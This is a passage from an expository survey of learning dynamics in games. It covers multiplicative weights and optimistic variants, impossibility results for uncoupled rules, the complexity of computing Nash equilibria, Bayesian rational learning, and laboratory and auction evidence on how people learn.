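which is always more than 1. As long as play stays away from the edge, the area grows exponentially, so players who start almost alike end up far apart.

Cheung and Piliouras show that the time a tiny difference takes to double is at most of order 1/η², where η is the step size. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, doubling takes about 140 rounds with a step size of 0.1 and about 14,000 with 0.01, so a forecast over a few hundred rounds can still be good if the step size is small. In their later paper, they point out that differences in total payoffs also matter less near the edge. Two players who show heads with probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% have very different totals but behave almost identically.

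### Where play does settle

At a strict equilibrium, each player's action remains the only best response even if the opponent deviates slightly. Its advantage over the alternatives adds up round after round, so their probabilities shrink towards zero. At a mixed equilibrium, no such advantage builds up, because each player is indifferent between the actions they mix.

Boone and Mertikopoulos, in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, report that for a broad family of learning rules, including multiplicative weights, a point attracts all nearby play only if it is a strict equilibrium. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium. Their own theorem is about combinations of action sets, one set per player. Play that starts near such a combination converges to it exactly when any player who leaves it loses by doing so. For example, if we add a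 third action to matching pennies, "walk away", that costs the player who chooses it 2 pennies, players who mostly choose heads or tails at first will quickly abandon the third action but keep circling between the other two.

Multiplicative weights does settle in some games with mixed equilibria. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) prove in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* that day-to-day play converges in almost all symmetric games with two actions per player, if the step size is small enough. In the demand-or-yield game, for example, if the players start with even slightly different probabilities, one ends up demanding and the other yielding. If they start with identical probabilities and a step size below 8/3, both approach the mixed equilibrium and earn 2/3 per round on average, whereas fictitious play can leave them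 earning nothing.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights

A small change to the rule stops the spiral in zero-sum games. In optimistic multiplicative weights, A plays each action with probability proportional to

exp(η × (its total payoff so far + its payoff in the latest round)).

The latest payoff therefore counts twice. To update, A multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × (2 × latest payoff − the payoff before it)) and rescales. Subtracting the earlier payoff removes the extra count it received in the previous round.

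A guesses that the next round's payoffs will resemble the latest ones, and reacts in advance. If the guess were always right, A would be like the imaginary player who sees each round's payoffs before choosing, and would have almost no regret. The guess is good if the opponent changes strategy slowly, as an opponent with a small step size does. In matching pennies, the players overshoot because each responds to the other's past strategies. The extra weight on the latest payoff makes up for this delay, and near the equilibrium the squared distance to it is now multiplied by about 1 − η² each round.

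Under the optimistic rule, with the starting point and step size from the table above, A shows heads 53% of the time and B 50% by round 10. By round 24 both are within half a percentage point of 50%.

The optimistic rule also lowers regret when all players use it. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, Syrgkanis and colleagues showed in 2015 that average regret can then fall like T^(−3/4) instead of T^(−1/2), in games with any number of players. In two-player zero-sum games, the duality gap of the average strategies falls like 1/T. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved in 2021 that each player's total regret grows no faster than a multiple of (ln T)⁴, and in 2025 Soleymani and colleagues reduced this to a multiple of ln T by varying the step size. Ignoring constants, (ln T)⁴ is smaller than √T only after about 200 billion rounds, so the improvement over √T is sometimes only theoretical.

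Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that day-to-day play converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. The KL divergence falls until play is close to the equilibrium, and from there each update brings play closer still. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removed the assumption of a single equilibrium. The result holds for any fixed step size below 1/3 when payoffs are between −1 and 1. The proof is difficult because multiplicative weights can slow down either when play approaches an equilibrium or when it approaches the edge of the strategy space, where probabilities barely change. With ChatGPT's help, Orabona found the argument that rules out play stopping at an edge point that isn't an equilibrium.

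These results assume that the players see each other's exact probabilities. If they see only drawn actions, each draw in matching pennies moves a player's log odds by about 2η, while the pull towards equilibrium takes about 1/η² rounds to have much effect. By then the random moves have shifted the log odds by about 2, enough to take a probability from 50% to 88%, however small η is. This is why, with noisy feedback, the statement that only strict equilibria attract play can extend to optimistic rules, even though these rules reach mixed equilibria when feedback is exact.

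*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimistic rule's convergence, under a mild condition, to a class of games in which any number of players have conflicting interests. But the optimistic rule isn't better in every game. In coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, Cheung and Piliouras found that small patches of starting points shrink under the plain rule and expand under the optimistic one, the reverse of what happens in zero-sum games.

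### Slow convergence near the edge

Even in zero-sum games, optimistic play can take arbitrarily long to settle. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game that has two actions per player. In the version below, the parameter δ is 0.01 and each cell gives the amount A pays B.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
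| top | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| bottom | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, A plays top 99% of the time and B plays left 49.5% of the time. If both start with equal probabilities, play goes through three stages.

1. B does better with right and moves towards it. This makes bottom expensive for A, who moves to top and soon plays it more than 99% of the time.
2. Left is now better for B, but by at most 0.01 per round, so B takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ to return to 49.5%. During all this time top is much cheaper than bottom, and A builds up a large lead for it.
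3. Once B passes 49.5%, bottom is cheaper for A. But A keeps playing top until the lead is gone, and meanwhile B moves far past the equilibrium towards left.

At the end of stage 3, A could gain a lot by switching to bottom, so the duality gap is still large after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can hold. The cycle then repeats with smaller swings. In Cai and colleagues' simulation, the probability of bottom fell so low that they needed 1,000 digits of precision.

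They blame the rule's long memory. Optimistic gradient descent adds a multiple of the payoffs directly to the probabilities, then adjusts them to form a valid mixed strategy. Its day-to-day gap falls like 1/√T, at a rate that doesn't depend on δ. Because an action's probability can't go below zero, the player keeps no record of how badly an abandoned action once did and can return to it quickly. However, the method's guarantees get worse faster as the number of actions grows.

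Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, give a more exact explanation for games whose only equilibrium uses every action. The KL divergence falls in every round, but the size of the drop depends on how much the players are mixing, and it is tiny near the edge. If the equilibrium is near the edge, play spends many rounds there. They prove that the number of rounds needed grows like exp(1/δ), where δ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 rounds when δ is 10% and 485 million when it is 5%.

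Someone who only wants to solve a game can avoid part of this problem by keeping the best strategies seen so far. With two actions per player, the smallest duality gap in the first T rounds falls roughly like 1/√T, whatever the equilibrium is. But those strategies may still be far from the equilibrium probabilities, because in such games players can be far from equilibrium and still have little to gain by switching strategies.

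### Long memory in potential games

In potential games, multiplicative weights with a small enough step size never lowers the potential from one round to the next. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this by showing that a player's new strategy always does at least as well against the latest payoffs as the old one. But when each player has m actions, getting near equilibrium can take a number of rounds that grows like 2^(c m log m), for some constant c > 0. Convergence can be this slow under other regularised rules too, and with step sizes that shrink like 1/t^α, with α below 1.

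The game is a variant of the spiral of payoffs that delays fictitious play. The players give every action some probability, but they still have to go through every cell in turn to reach the best one. While they play one cell, the actions they will need later fall further behind, by an amount proportional to t. An action's deficit must stay below about 1/η for the players to use it regularly, and 1/η grows only like t^α, so the later actions get almost no probability.

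The same inertia can make play look settled when it isn't. If one action has paid 1 and another 0 for 10,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap, the player needs another 10,000 rounds to become indifferent between them, whatever the step size. With η = 0.01, the probability of the now-better action stays below 1% for the first 9,500 of those rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that players who take turns and switch only when they gain at least ε will get close to equilibrium, but their bound on the time is exponential in 1/ε².

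### Which kind of convergence a model of behaviour needs

In a long zero-sum game, convergence of the average strategies is enough to predict what players with low regret earn, but not what they will play at a particular time. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes, so voters in any one election face that year's positions rather than the average.

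The distinction also affects how we should test the theory. Bailey and Piliouras argue that if people play close to equilibrium in zero-sum games, they can't be using multiplicative weights or similar rules. A good test is to look for slow waves in the players' choices, since overall frequencies approach equilibrium either way. With a step size of 0.1, a cycle in matching pennies takes about 63 rounds, short enough to show up in a laboratory session. In games with strict equilibria, players may repeat the same choices for hundreds of rounds only because they have a long memory, so we have to check for equilibrium by calculating what each player could gain by switching now.

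## Can any learning rule reach Nash equilibrium in every game?

Fictitious play and multiplicative weights reach Nash equilibrium in some kinds of games and cycle in others, such as Shapley's and Jordan's. A more sophisticated rule might do better, but it could still face three obstacles. Players may know too little about one another, an equilibrium may take too long to compute, and the equilibria may form a set whose shape prevents any smooth adjustment process from converging to it. Each obstacle depends on its own assumptions, so a rule can avoid it by violating one of them.

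### Players who know only their own payoffs

The rules described so far respond to a player's own payoffs and to what the others do, but never to what the others want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. In their model, time is continuous and each player's strategy changes according to

rate of change of x_i = F_i(x_1, …, x_n; u_i),

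where x_1, …, x_n are the players' current strategies and u_i is player i's own payoff function. F_i can be any smooth function, and the players need not be trying to earn more. If F_i could also depend on the other players' payoffs, convergence would be easy, because everyone could compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule of this form converges in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. Convergence here means that play approaches the equilibrium from every starting point and that small deviations from it die out exponentially.

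One of their proofs uses a relabelled version of Jordan's three-player game. Each player shows heads or tails and wants to differ from the next player, with player 1 coming after player 3. Player i earns 1 for showing tails against the next player's heads, a_i for showing heads against tails, and nothing if the coins match. Player i is indifferent between heads and tails only if the next player shows heads with probability a_i/(1 + a_i), so each player's payoffs determine the next player's equilibrium strategy. If every a_i is 1, all three show heads half the time at equilibrium.

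1. In this original game, suppose that player 1 shows heads 55% of the time and the others 50%.
2. Now change only player 3's payoffs, so that a_3 = 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22. In the new game these same strategies are the equilibrium, so under a convergent rule nobody moves.
3. Player 1's payoffs and everyone's current strategies are the same in both games. An uncoupled player 1 therefore doesn't move in the original game either.
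4. The same argument works for any probability near 50% and for each of the three players.

So when a single player deviates from the original equilibrium, the rule doesn't move that player back. The volume of a small patch of strategies around the equilibrium changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three players' responses to their own deviations. All three responses are zero, so the patch doesn't shrink, as it would have to if every small deviation died out. The rule therefore can't be convergent.

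Uncoupled rules also fail in Hart and Mas-Colell's second example, where two players choose points in a disk and the equilibrium is strict, so the players' indifference at a mixed equilibrium does not explain the failure. Aumann and Brandenburger observed that if rational players know their own payoffs and the others' strategies, they are already at equilibrium. An uncoupled player has exactly this information, so players can recognise an equilibrium, but the information isn't enough to get them to one.

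In zero-sum games, requiring a learning rule to be uncoupled makes no difference, because a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half-jokingly, that coordination is conserved, so if the equilibrium concept doesn't involve any, the learning rule has to supply it.

### What memory can repair

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that players react only to current strategies and keep no other record. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) lets players also track how their payoffs have been changing. In one such rule, each player responds to the current payoffs plus γ times their rate of change, which roughly forecasts the payoffs γ units of time ahead. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses a similar forecast when play happens in separate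 rounds.

In the three-player game above, continuous-time multiplicative weights spirals away from the equilibrium. With a perfect forecast, it spirals inwards if γ is greater than 1. But if we divide all the payoffs by ten, play moves ten times more slowly, and γ must be greater than 10. A player with a fixed γ therefore reaches equilibrium at some stakes but not at others.

Toonsi and Shamma show that this limitation is general. For any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all their actions, some uncoupled rule with memory converges to it from nearby starting points. But every rule in the family they study fails in some version of the three-player game with different stakes. They also find that some mixed equilibria, such as the one in a two-action coordination game, attract play only if the rule's memory is unstable. They consider such rules "unsuitable, if not irrational, as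 a model of learning". *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025) strengthens the result about failure by constructing pairs of games such that no single rule can settle on the mixed equilibrium of both.

### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists, but his proof gives no quick way to find one. Computer scientists compare this task to a puzzle about an enormous network of points joined by one-way links. Each point has at most one link in and one link out, and we know a point where a path begins. That path must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take exponentially many steps. The problems that reduce to this puzzle form a class called PPAD.

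In papers published in 2009, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in three-player games is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved the same for two players. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that computing an exact equilibrium with three players is complete for another class, FIXP, which concerns exact solutions of fixed-point equations. Some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibrium probabilities, so a computer can't write them out in full.

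These results matter for learning because a group of players following rules is itself an algorithm. As Hartline puts it, if algorithms can't find equilibria in general, neither can people, whether they interact or not. If each player did a modest amount of computation per round, and play in every game got very close to equilibrium within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, then simulating the players would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Most researchers believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

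Even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to compute. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, shows that for some fixed error, finding an approximate equilibrium with n actions per player takes about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. The result assumes that solving the network puzzle takes nearly exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, extend it to any error below 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are enough players. Any choice of strategies has an error of at most 1, since no player can gain more than that by switching. For two players, the best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of about 0.31.

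Deng and colleagues also discuss recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude, which report faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Such algorithms would refute a similar assumption about 3-SAT, but they don't directly contradict the one about PPAD, which allows for speedups of the size reported.

These are all worst-case results. They don't rule out fast learning in zero-sum games, where equilibria are easy to compute, or a rule that converges in every game but sometimes takes exponentially long.

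### When the equilibria form a ring

In some games, no smooth adjustment rule is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium, even with unlimited knowledge and computing power. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues prove this in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), using a game that Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| b | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
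| c | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. We can visit them in the order aa, ac, bc, bb, cb, ca and back to aa, where the row player's action comes first. At each step one player changes action and is indifferent between the old and new actions, so every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a ring in the space of strategies.

Milionis and colleagues consider continuous, deterministic rules under which play stays at an equilibrium once it is there. They call a rule Nash convergent if some continuous measure of distance falls along every path until play reaches equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. Using algebraic topology, they prove that no rule for this game can satisfy these conditions.

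Suppose a film is stretched across the ring, with each point of the film representing a pair of strategies. The learning rule moves these points, but the edge of the film stays still because it consists of equilibria. If the rule is Nash convergent, the whole film eventually lies within a thin tube around the ring. But a film can't span the ring while staying inside the tube unless it tears. A continuous rule can't tear the film, so it can't be Nash convergent in this game.

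The theorem rules out convergence in which play near the equilibria stays near them, but it allows convergence without this property, as in a flow on a disk that Milionis and colleagues discuss. Every point moves upwards until it reaches the edge, where all points are at rest. If the edge is the set of equilibria, every path ends at one. But a tiny error at the bottom edge can move play just above it, and play then crosses the whole disk before it stops.

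It also relies on a degenerate game. In a nondegenerate game, the equilibria are isolated points, and a trivial rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it is Nash convergent, though the players must already know where that equilibrium is. Milionis and colleagues extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria in a range of nearby games, most of them nondegenerate, but only by requiring every approximate equilibrium to be a resting point.

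Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the obstacle in ordinary games is computing the next step. Under the trivial rule, a single step reveals a line that passes through the equilibrium. They show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time, so taking one step is as hard as solving the game. They conjecture that if any rule converges in every game and each of its steps is easy to compute, every problem in PPAD is easy. This doesn't follow from the hardness of computing an equilibrium, because the rule might take exponentially many easy steps. They prove a weaker version for rules whose distance measure is also easy to compute. They also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to work for the full conjecture, because a convergent rule could look like a familiar one for so long that watching it would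 give no clue to where the equilibrium is.

Some researchers therefore now study where play ends up rather than which rules reach equilibrium. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) study a family of no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, in continuous time. They prove that if a region of strategies attracts all nearby play, no player can gain by switching from a combination of single actions inside the region to one outside it. In Shapley's game, the smallest set that players never gain by leaving consists of the six cells where someone scores. But this condition isn't sufficient, because Abbadi and colleagues also construct a three-player game with such a set from which play drifts away.

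### Searching at random

The theorems about uncoupled rules and the ring don't apply to random rules, because both assume deterministic play. Each player can check, using only their own payoffs, whether they are best-responding, and if everyone is, they are at equilibrium. So players can keep their current strategy when it is a best response and choose one at random otherwise.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), show that a rule that remembers only the last two rounds can reach equilibrium in any game that has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. A player repeats the last action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and the player's own action was a best response. Otherwise the player picks an action uniformly at random. Play eventually reaches the same equilibrium twice in a row and then stays there. If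 only one of the N combinations of actions is an equilibrium, this takes roughly N² + N rounds on average, which is 90 rounds for two players with three actions each and about a million for ten players with two actions each.

To reach a mixed equilibrium, players need to judge whether a whole mixture is good enough. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young have each player form a hypothesis about the opponent's mixed strategy and play a nearly optimal response to it. From time to time the player compares the hypothesis with a long sample of the opponent's play and replaces it with a random new one if the two differ too much. Their later rule, in *Regret Testing* (2006), doesn't require players to know that they have an opponent.

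1. The player chooses a mixed strategy and uses it for a long block of rounds, except for occasional experiments with each action.
2. At the end of the block, the player compares what each action earned in the experiments with what the mixed strategy earned.
3. If some action did better by more than a fixed tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

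With suitable settings, play in any two-player game is close to equilibrium in almost all rounds. It doesn't stay there permanently, because a good strategy sometimes fails the test by chance, and the search starts again.

The search is slow even in a game as simple as matching pennies. With a tolerance of 0.1, a player needs about 1,000 trials of each action to measure its average payoff accurately enough. If experiments take up 5% of rounds, split evenly between the two actions, one block lasts 40,000 rounds. When both players draw new strategies, the chance that both pass the next test is about 1%, so they need over a hundred blocks on average, or several million rounds.

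With many players, every uncoupled rule is extremely slow in some games. Deng and colleagues cite a theorem by Babichenko and Rubinstein about games with two actions per player, in which each player initially knows only their own payoffs. In some of these games, the players must exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of players before most of them are close to best-responding. Each action reveals at most one bit, so this takes exponentially many rounds of play. The result relies on no unproved assumption and also covers randomized rules. But the payoff table of such a game also doubles in size with each extra player, so the bound concerns large groups rather than two-player games.

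Random search therefore answers the question in principle, but it's a poor account of learning, because a player who fails a test throws away everything learned so far and the next guess is no more likely to be right than the first.

### Rational players who learn about each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) takes the opposite approach and assumes highly sophisticated players. Each player knows their own payoffs, cares about future rounds as well as the current one, and starts with a prior over the opponent's strategies for the whole repeated game. They play an optimal plan given their beliefs, which they update by Bayes' rule. If each prior gives positive weight to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition known as a "grain of truth", the players' forecasts become accurate and play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium of the repeated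 game. Kalai and Lehrer also prove this under a somewhat weaker condition.

Suppose that A's prior gives weight w to B's actual strategy and that this strategy is deterministic. However long the game lasts, the prior then gives B's sequence of actions a probability of at least w. Each time A gives B's next action a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves. If w is 1/1,000, this can happen at most nine times. Smaller errors also lower the probability of the sequence, which cannot fall below w, so A's errors must shrink towards zero.

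In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round t, or until betrayed, and then defect forever, and gives positive probability to every t, including "never". If A's best plan is to defect from round 20 and B's from round 35, they cooperate for 19 rounds, A defects in round 20, and both defect from then on. If neither plans to defect first, they cooperate forever, and each grows more confident that the other will keep cooperating. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game, although cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round. The theorem yields equilibrium of the single round only if players are myopic, and it doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

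Kalai and Lehrer's result does not require players to start at equilibrium, agree on a prior or know each other's payoffs, but it depends heavily on the condition on beliefs. A fictitious player in matching pennies violates that condition, because the prior rules out an opponent who reacts to past play.

Giving players broader priors creates another problem, as Nachbar shows in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). Suppose that A's optimal plan in matching pennies is deterministic. Then B has a strategy that shows the opposite of A's coin in every round. If A's prior gives that strategy positive weight, A should learn to predict it and start winning. But the strategy beats A's plan in every round, so the plan can't be optimal. Nachbar proves for a broad class of repeated games that if players consider a rich enough set of strategies, and can learn to predict any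 of them, their own best plans fall outside the set. The argument extends to mixed plans, as long as the set also includes deterministic versions of them.

Foster and Young reach a harsher conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose a small random amount, drawn once and known only to the player concerned, shifts each payoff in matching pennies. There are only countably many possible records of play, so a player's forecasts can take only countably many values, and the chance that one of them makes the player exactly indifferent is zero. A player who cares only about the current round therefore always has a single best choice, heads or tails, and is certain to make it. But one player loses each round, and the loser must have given the winner's choice a probability of about one half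 or less. Since that choice was certain, at least one forecast is badly wrong in every round, however the players learn. Foster and Young extend the result to players who care about the future.

The two objections show that open-mindedness is not enough to meet the condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, and that in some games rational players can't meet it at all. The theorem still holds, and it is useful when both players' behaviour comes from a known, limited list, as in the prisoner's dilemma example. In effect, the grain of truth condition supplies the information about the other player that an uncoupled rule leaves out.

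Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided Nachbar's problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) by constructing a set of strategies that includes every computable one and the optimal strategies of players who hold beliefs over the set. The players consult an idealised oracle that answers questions about what other players with the same oracle will do. It may answer at random when a question would otherwise lead to a contradiction, so a player who tries to do the opposite of another player's next move can't always succeed. If players regularly draw one hypothesis from their beliefs and act on it for a while, they come to play approximate equilibria of the repeated game. Computers can't implement the oracle exactly, but they can approximate it as closely as we like.

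## Do real players learn in these ways?

Theorists have mostly studied learning rules they could prove something about. To test whether people learn in these ways, economists since the 1990s have fitted learning rules to the choices of laboratory subjects who play the same game many times for money, and more recently to the bids of advertisers in online auctions.

### Memory and reinforcement in the laboratory

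Cheung and Friedman (1997), in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, tested a model that ranges from fictitious play to Cournot's rule of responding only to the last round. A round followed by k others gets weight γ^k, and a player's forecast is the weighted share of rounds in which the opponent used each action. The model is fictitious play when γ = 1 and Cournot's rule when γ = 0. If an opponent has shown heads three times and then tails twice, a player with γ = 1 puts the chance of heads at 60%, one with γ = ½ at 23%, and one with γ = 0 at zero.

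Some subjects behaved like fictitious players, others like Cournot's spring owners, and some fell in between. When Cheung and Friedman fitted a single γ to everybody, the model did significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions. For example, if half the players have γ = 0 and the other half have γ = 1, an intermediate value doesn't describe any of them.

People can also learn by reinforcement, repeating actions that have earned high payoffs without forecasting the opponent or working out what other actions would have earned. In Roth and Erev's version, each action has a propensity, a positive number, and the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. After each round, the player adds the payoff, measured from the lowest possible one, to the propensity of the action just used. If two actions both start at 5 and the first earns 2, its probability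 rises from 50% to 58%. If both start at 50, the same payoff raises it only to 51%. Propensities grow as payoffs accumulate, so learning slows down with experience, as it does in fictitious play.

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, applied such models to three games in which players move in turn. The games have similar equilibria, but subjects approached equilibrium in only two of them and not in the third, the ultimatum game. The models tracked behavior well in all three. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In equilibrium, the responder accepts almost any offer. But a responder who rejects a tiny offer loses very little and so learns slowly to accept, while a proposer whose greedy offer is rejected loses a lot and quickly learns to offer more.

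Erev and Roth's 1998 article, *Predicting How People Play Games*, covers games whose only equilibrium is mixed. They collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of such a game and added a new one. They tested prediction rather than fit by simulating each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. A reinforcement model with one parameter, the size of the initial propensities, consistently predicted play better than equilibrium did. Letting players forget old payoffs and occasionally experiment improved the predictions, but so did using a randomised form of fictitious play. The results are therefore stronger evidence against equilibrium play than against belief-based learning.

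### A model that contains both kinds of learning

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, put belief learning and reinforcement into one formula. Each action j has an attraction A_j. In round t, with b_t as the opponent's action, the player updates

N(t) = ρ N(t−1) + 1,

A_j(t) = [φ N(t−1) A_j(t−1) + w_j u(j, b_t)] / N(t),

where w_j is 1 if the player used action j in round t and δ if not. The player then chooses action j with probability proportional to exp(λ A_j(t)), the logit formula of smooth fictitious play. The parameter δ measures how much the player cares about payoffs that an unused action would have earned. φ is the rate at which old attractions fade, and N counts experience, which fades at the rate ρ. Particular values give rules that have already appeared.

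| Rule | δ | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheung and Friedman's weighted beliefs, with logit choice | 1 | γ | γ |
| Multiplicative weights with step size λ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement by total payoffs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that N starts at 1. It then stays at 1, so the attractions add up payoffs instead of averaging them. The last row is close to Erev and Roth's basic model, except that their players choose in proportion to the totals themselves.

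Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of three sets of experimental data and used them to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so subjects responded to forgone payoffs, but only about half as strongly as to payoffs they received. φ was between 0.8 and 1, and ρ ranged from 0 to φ. With φ at 0.9 and ρ at 0, a payoff loses half its influence in about seven rounds. The combined model generally beat both special cases. Belief learning did better in some constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total and fictitious play has its strongest guarantees.

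A model with this many parameters can fit data more easily, so predicting unseen choices is a more convincing test. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong later replaced most of the parameters with functions of the player's experience, leaving one to estimate. In seven games, the simpler model predicted play in new games as well as the original did, and reliably better than a one-parameter equilibrium model that allows for mistakes.

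### What players say they believe

All these studies infer beliefs from choices. Nyarko and Schotter asked for them directly in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002). Pairs of subjects played a constant-sum game with two actions each for 60 rounds, and before each round they stated how likely the opponent was to choose each action. The experimenters paid them for accuracy, with a penalty that grew with the square of the error. Someone who thinks the chance of an action is p and reports r expects a penalty proportional to

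p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = p, so a subject who wants to earn as much as possible should report honestly.

The stated beliefs differed sharply from those that fictitious play or Cournot's rule would produce from the same record. Fictitious play forecasts barely move after a few dozen rounds, but the subjects' forecasts kept changing widely. A model built on the stated beliefs explained the subjects' choices better than models built on the calculated beliefs, reinforcement or experience-weighted attraction. People in this experiment apparently responded to their beliefs, though not to the opponent's average play. It is less clear how they formed those beliefs, and asking for a forecast before every round may make people think more about the opponent.

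### Why it is hard to tell the rules apart

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed known rules and ran the standard statistical tests on their choices. The tests often failed to identify the rule that had produced the data, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons.

In matching pennies, reinforcement learning and belief learning can be impossible to tell apart, however much data there is. Suppose a player with an experience-weighted attraction rule shows heads and wins. Heads is credited with the payoff of +1, and tails, which would have earned −1, is credited with −δ, so heads gains 1 + δ relative to tails. If the player loses, heads falls behind by the same amount. So δ only multiplies the difference between the two attractions by 1 + δ, and λ multiplies that difference too. If both start without a preference,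 a reinforcement learner (δ = 0) with λ = 0.2 and a belief learner (δ = 1) with λ = 0.1 choose heads with identical probabilities in every round.

If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the rules differ, because a reinforcement learner changes nothing after a loss. But then the conclusion depends on whether subjects think of losing as earning nothing or as falling short.

Experimenters can also look for the patterns that learning rules produce. In one test, fixed pairs of subjects played two games, at low and at high stakes. Smooth fictitious play should settle at equilibrium in one game and, at high enough stakes, cycle in the other as in Shapley's example. Average play was close to equilibrium in every treatment, although subjects' choices cycled substantially. Another experiment used games in which players should abandon one action if play cycles but keep using it in equilibrium. Subjects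 used that action less when learning theory predicted a cycle, a difference that equilibrium does not predict, but they did not come close to abandoning it.

People have also played against computers that ran learning models. When the people strayed from the equilibrium frequencies, the computers moved towards the best response, but too weakly to earn significantly more. If these models describe people correctly, people are poor at exploiting such deviations. Other evidence suggests that people notice and exploit patterns over time that these models ignore.

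Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) tested whether players could learn a fair and efficient correlated equilibrium from experience alone, without a mediator's recommendations. Simple adaptive rules accounted for much of the play they observed. This fits regret theory better than Nash equilibrium theory, because regret depends on the joint record of play rather than on each player's action frequencies taken separately.

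### Inferring advertisers' values from low regret

Analysts may not need to know which rule a player uses. In a sponsored search auction, advertisers bid for places beside search results and pay only when somebody clicks. In the usual generalised second-price auction, the price per click is roughly the lowest bid that would have kept the advertiser in the same place. The search engine sees every bid but doesn't know what a click is worth to each advertiser. Economists used to infer these values by assuming that the bids form an equilibrium and working backwards. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that an advertiser's regret is small.

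Let v be the advertiser's value per click, which stays constant, and ε the average regret. For any fixed bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the number of extra clicks per period that the advertiser would have received by always bidding b′, and ΔC(b′) the extra cost, with everyone else's bids unchanged. Regret is at most ε if, for every b′,

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

The search engine can calculate ΔP and ΔC because it knows the rules and all the bids. Comparison with each alternative bid rules out some pairs (v, ε), and the pairs that remain form what Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set. The set is convex because each comparison keeps only the pairs on one side of a straight line.

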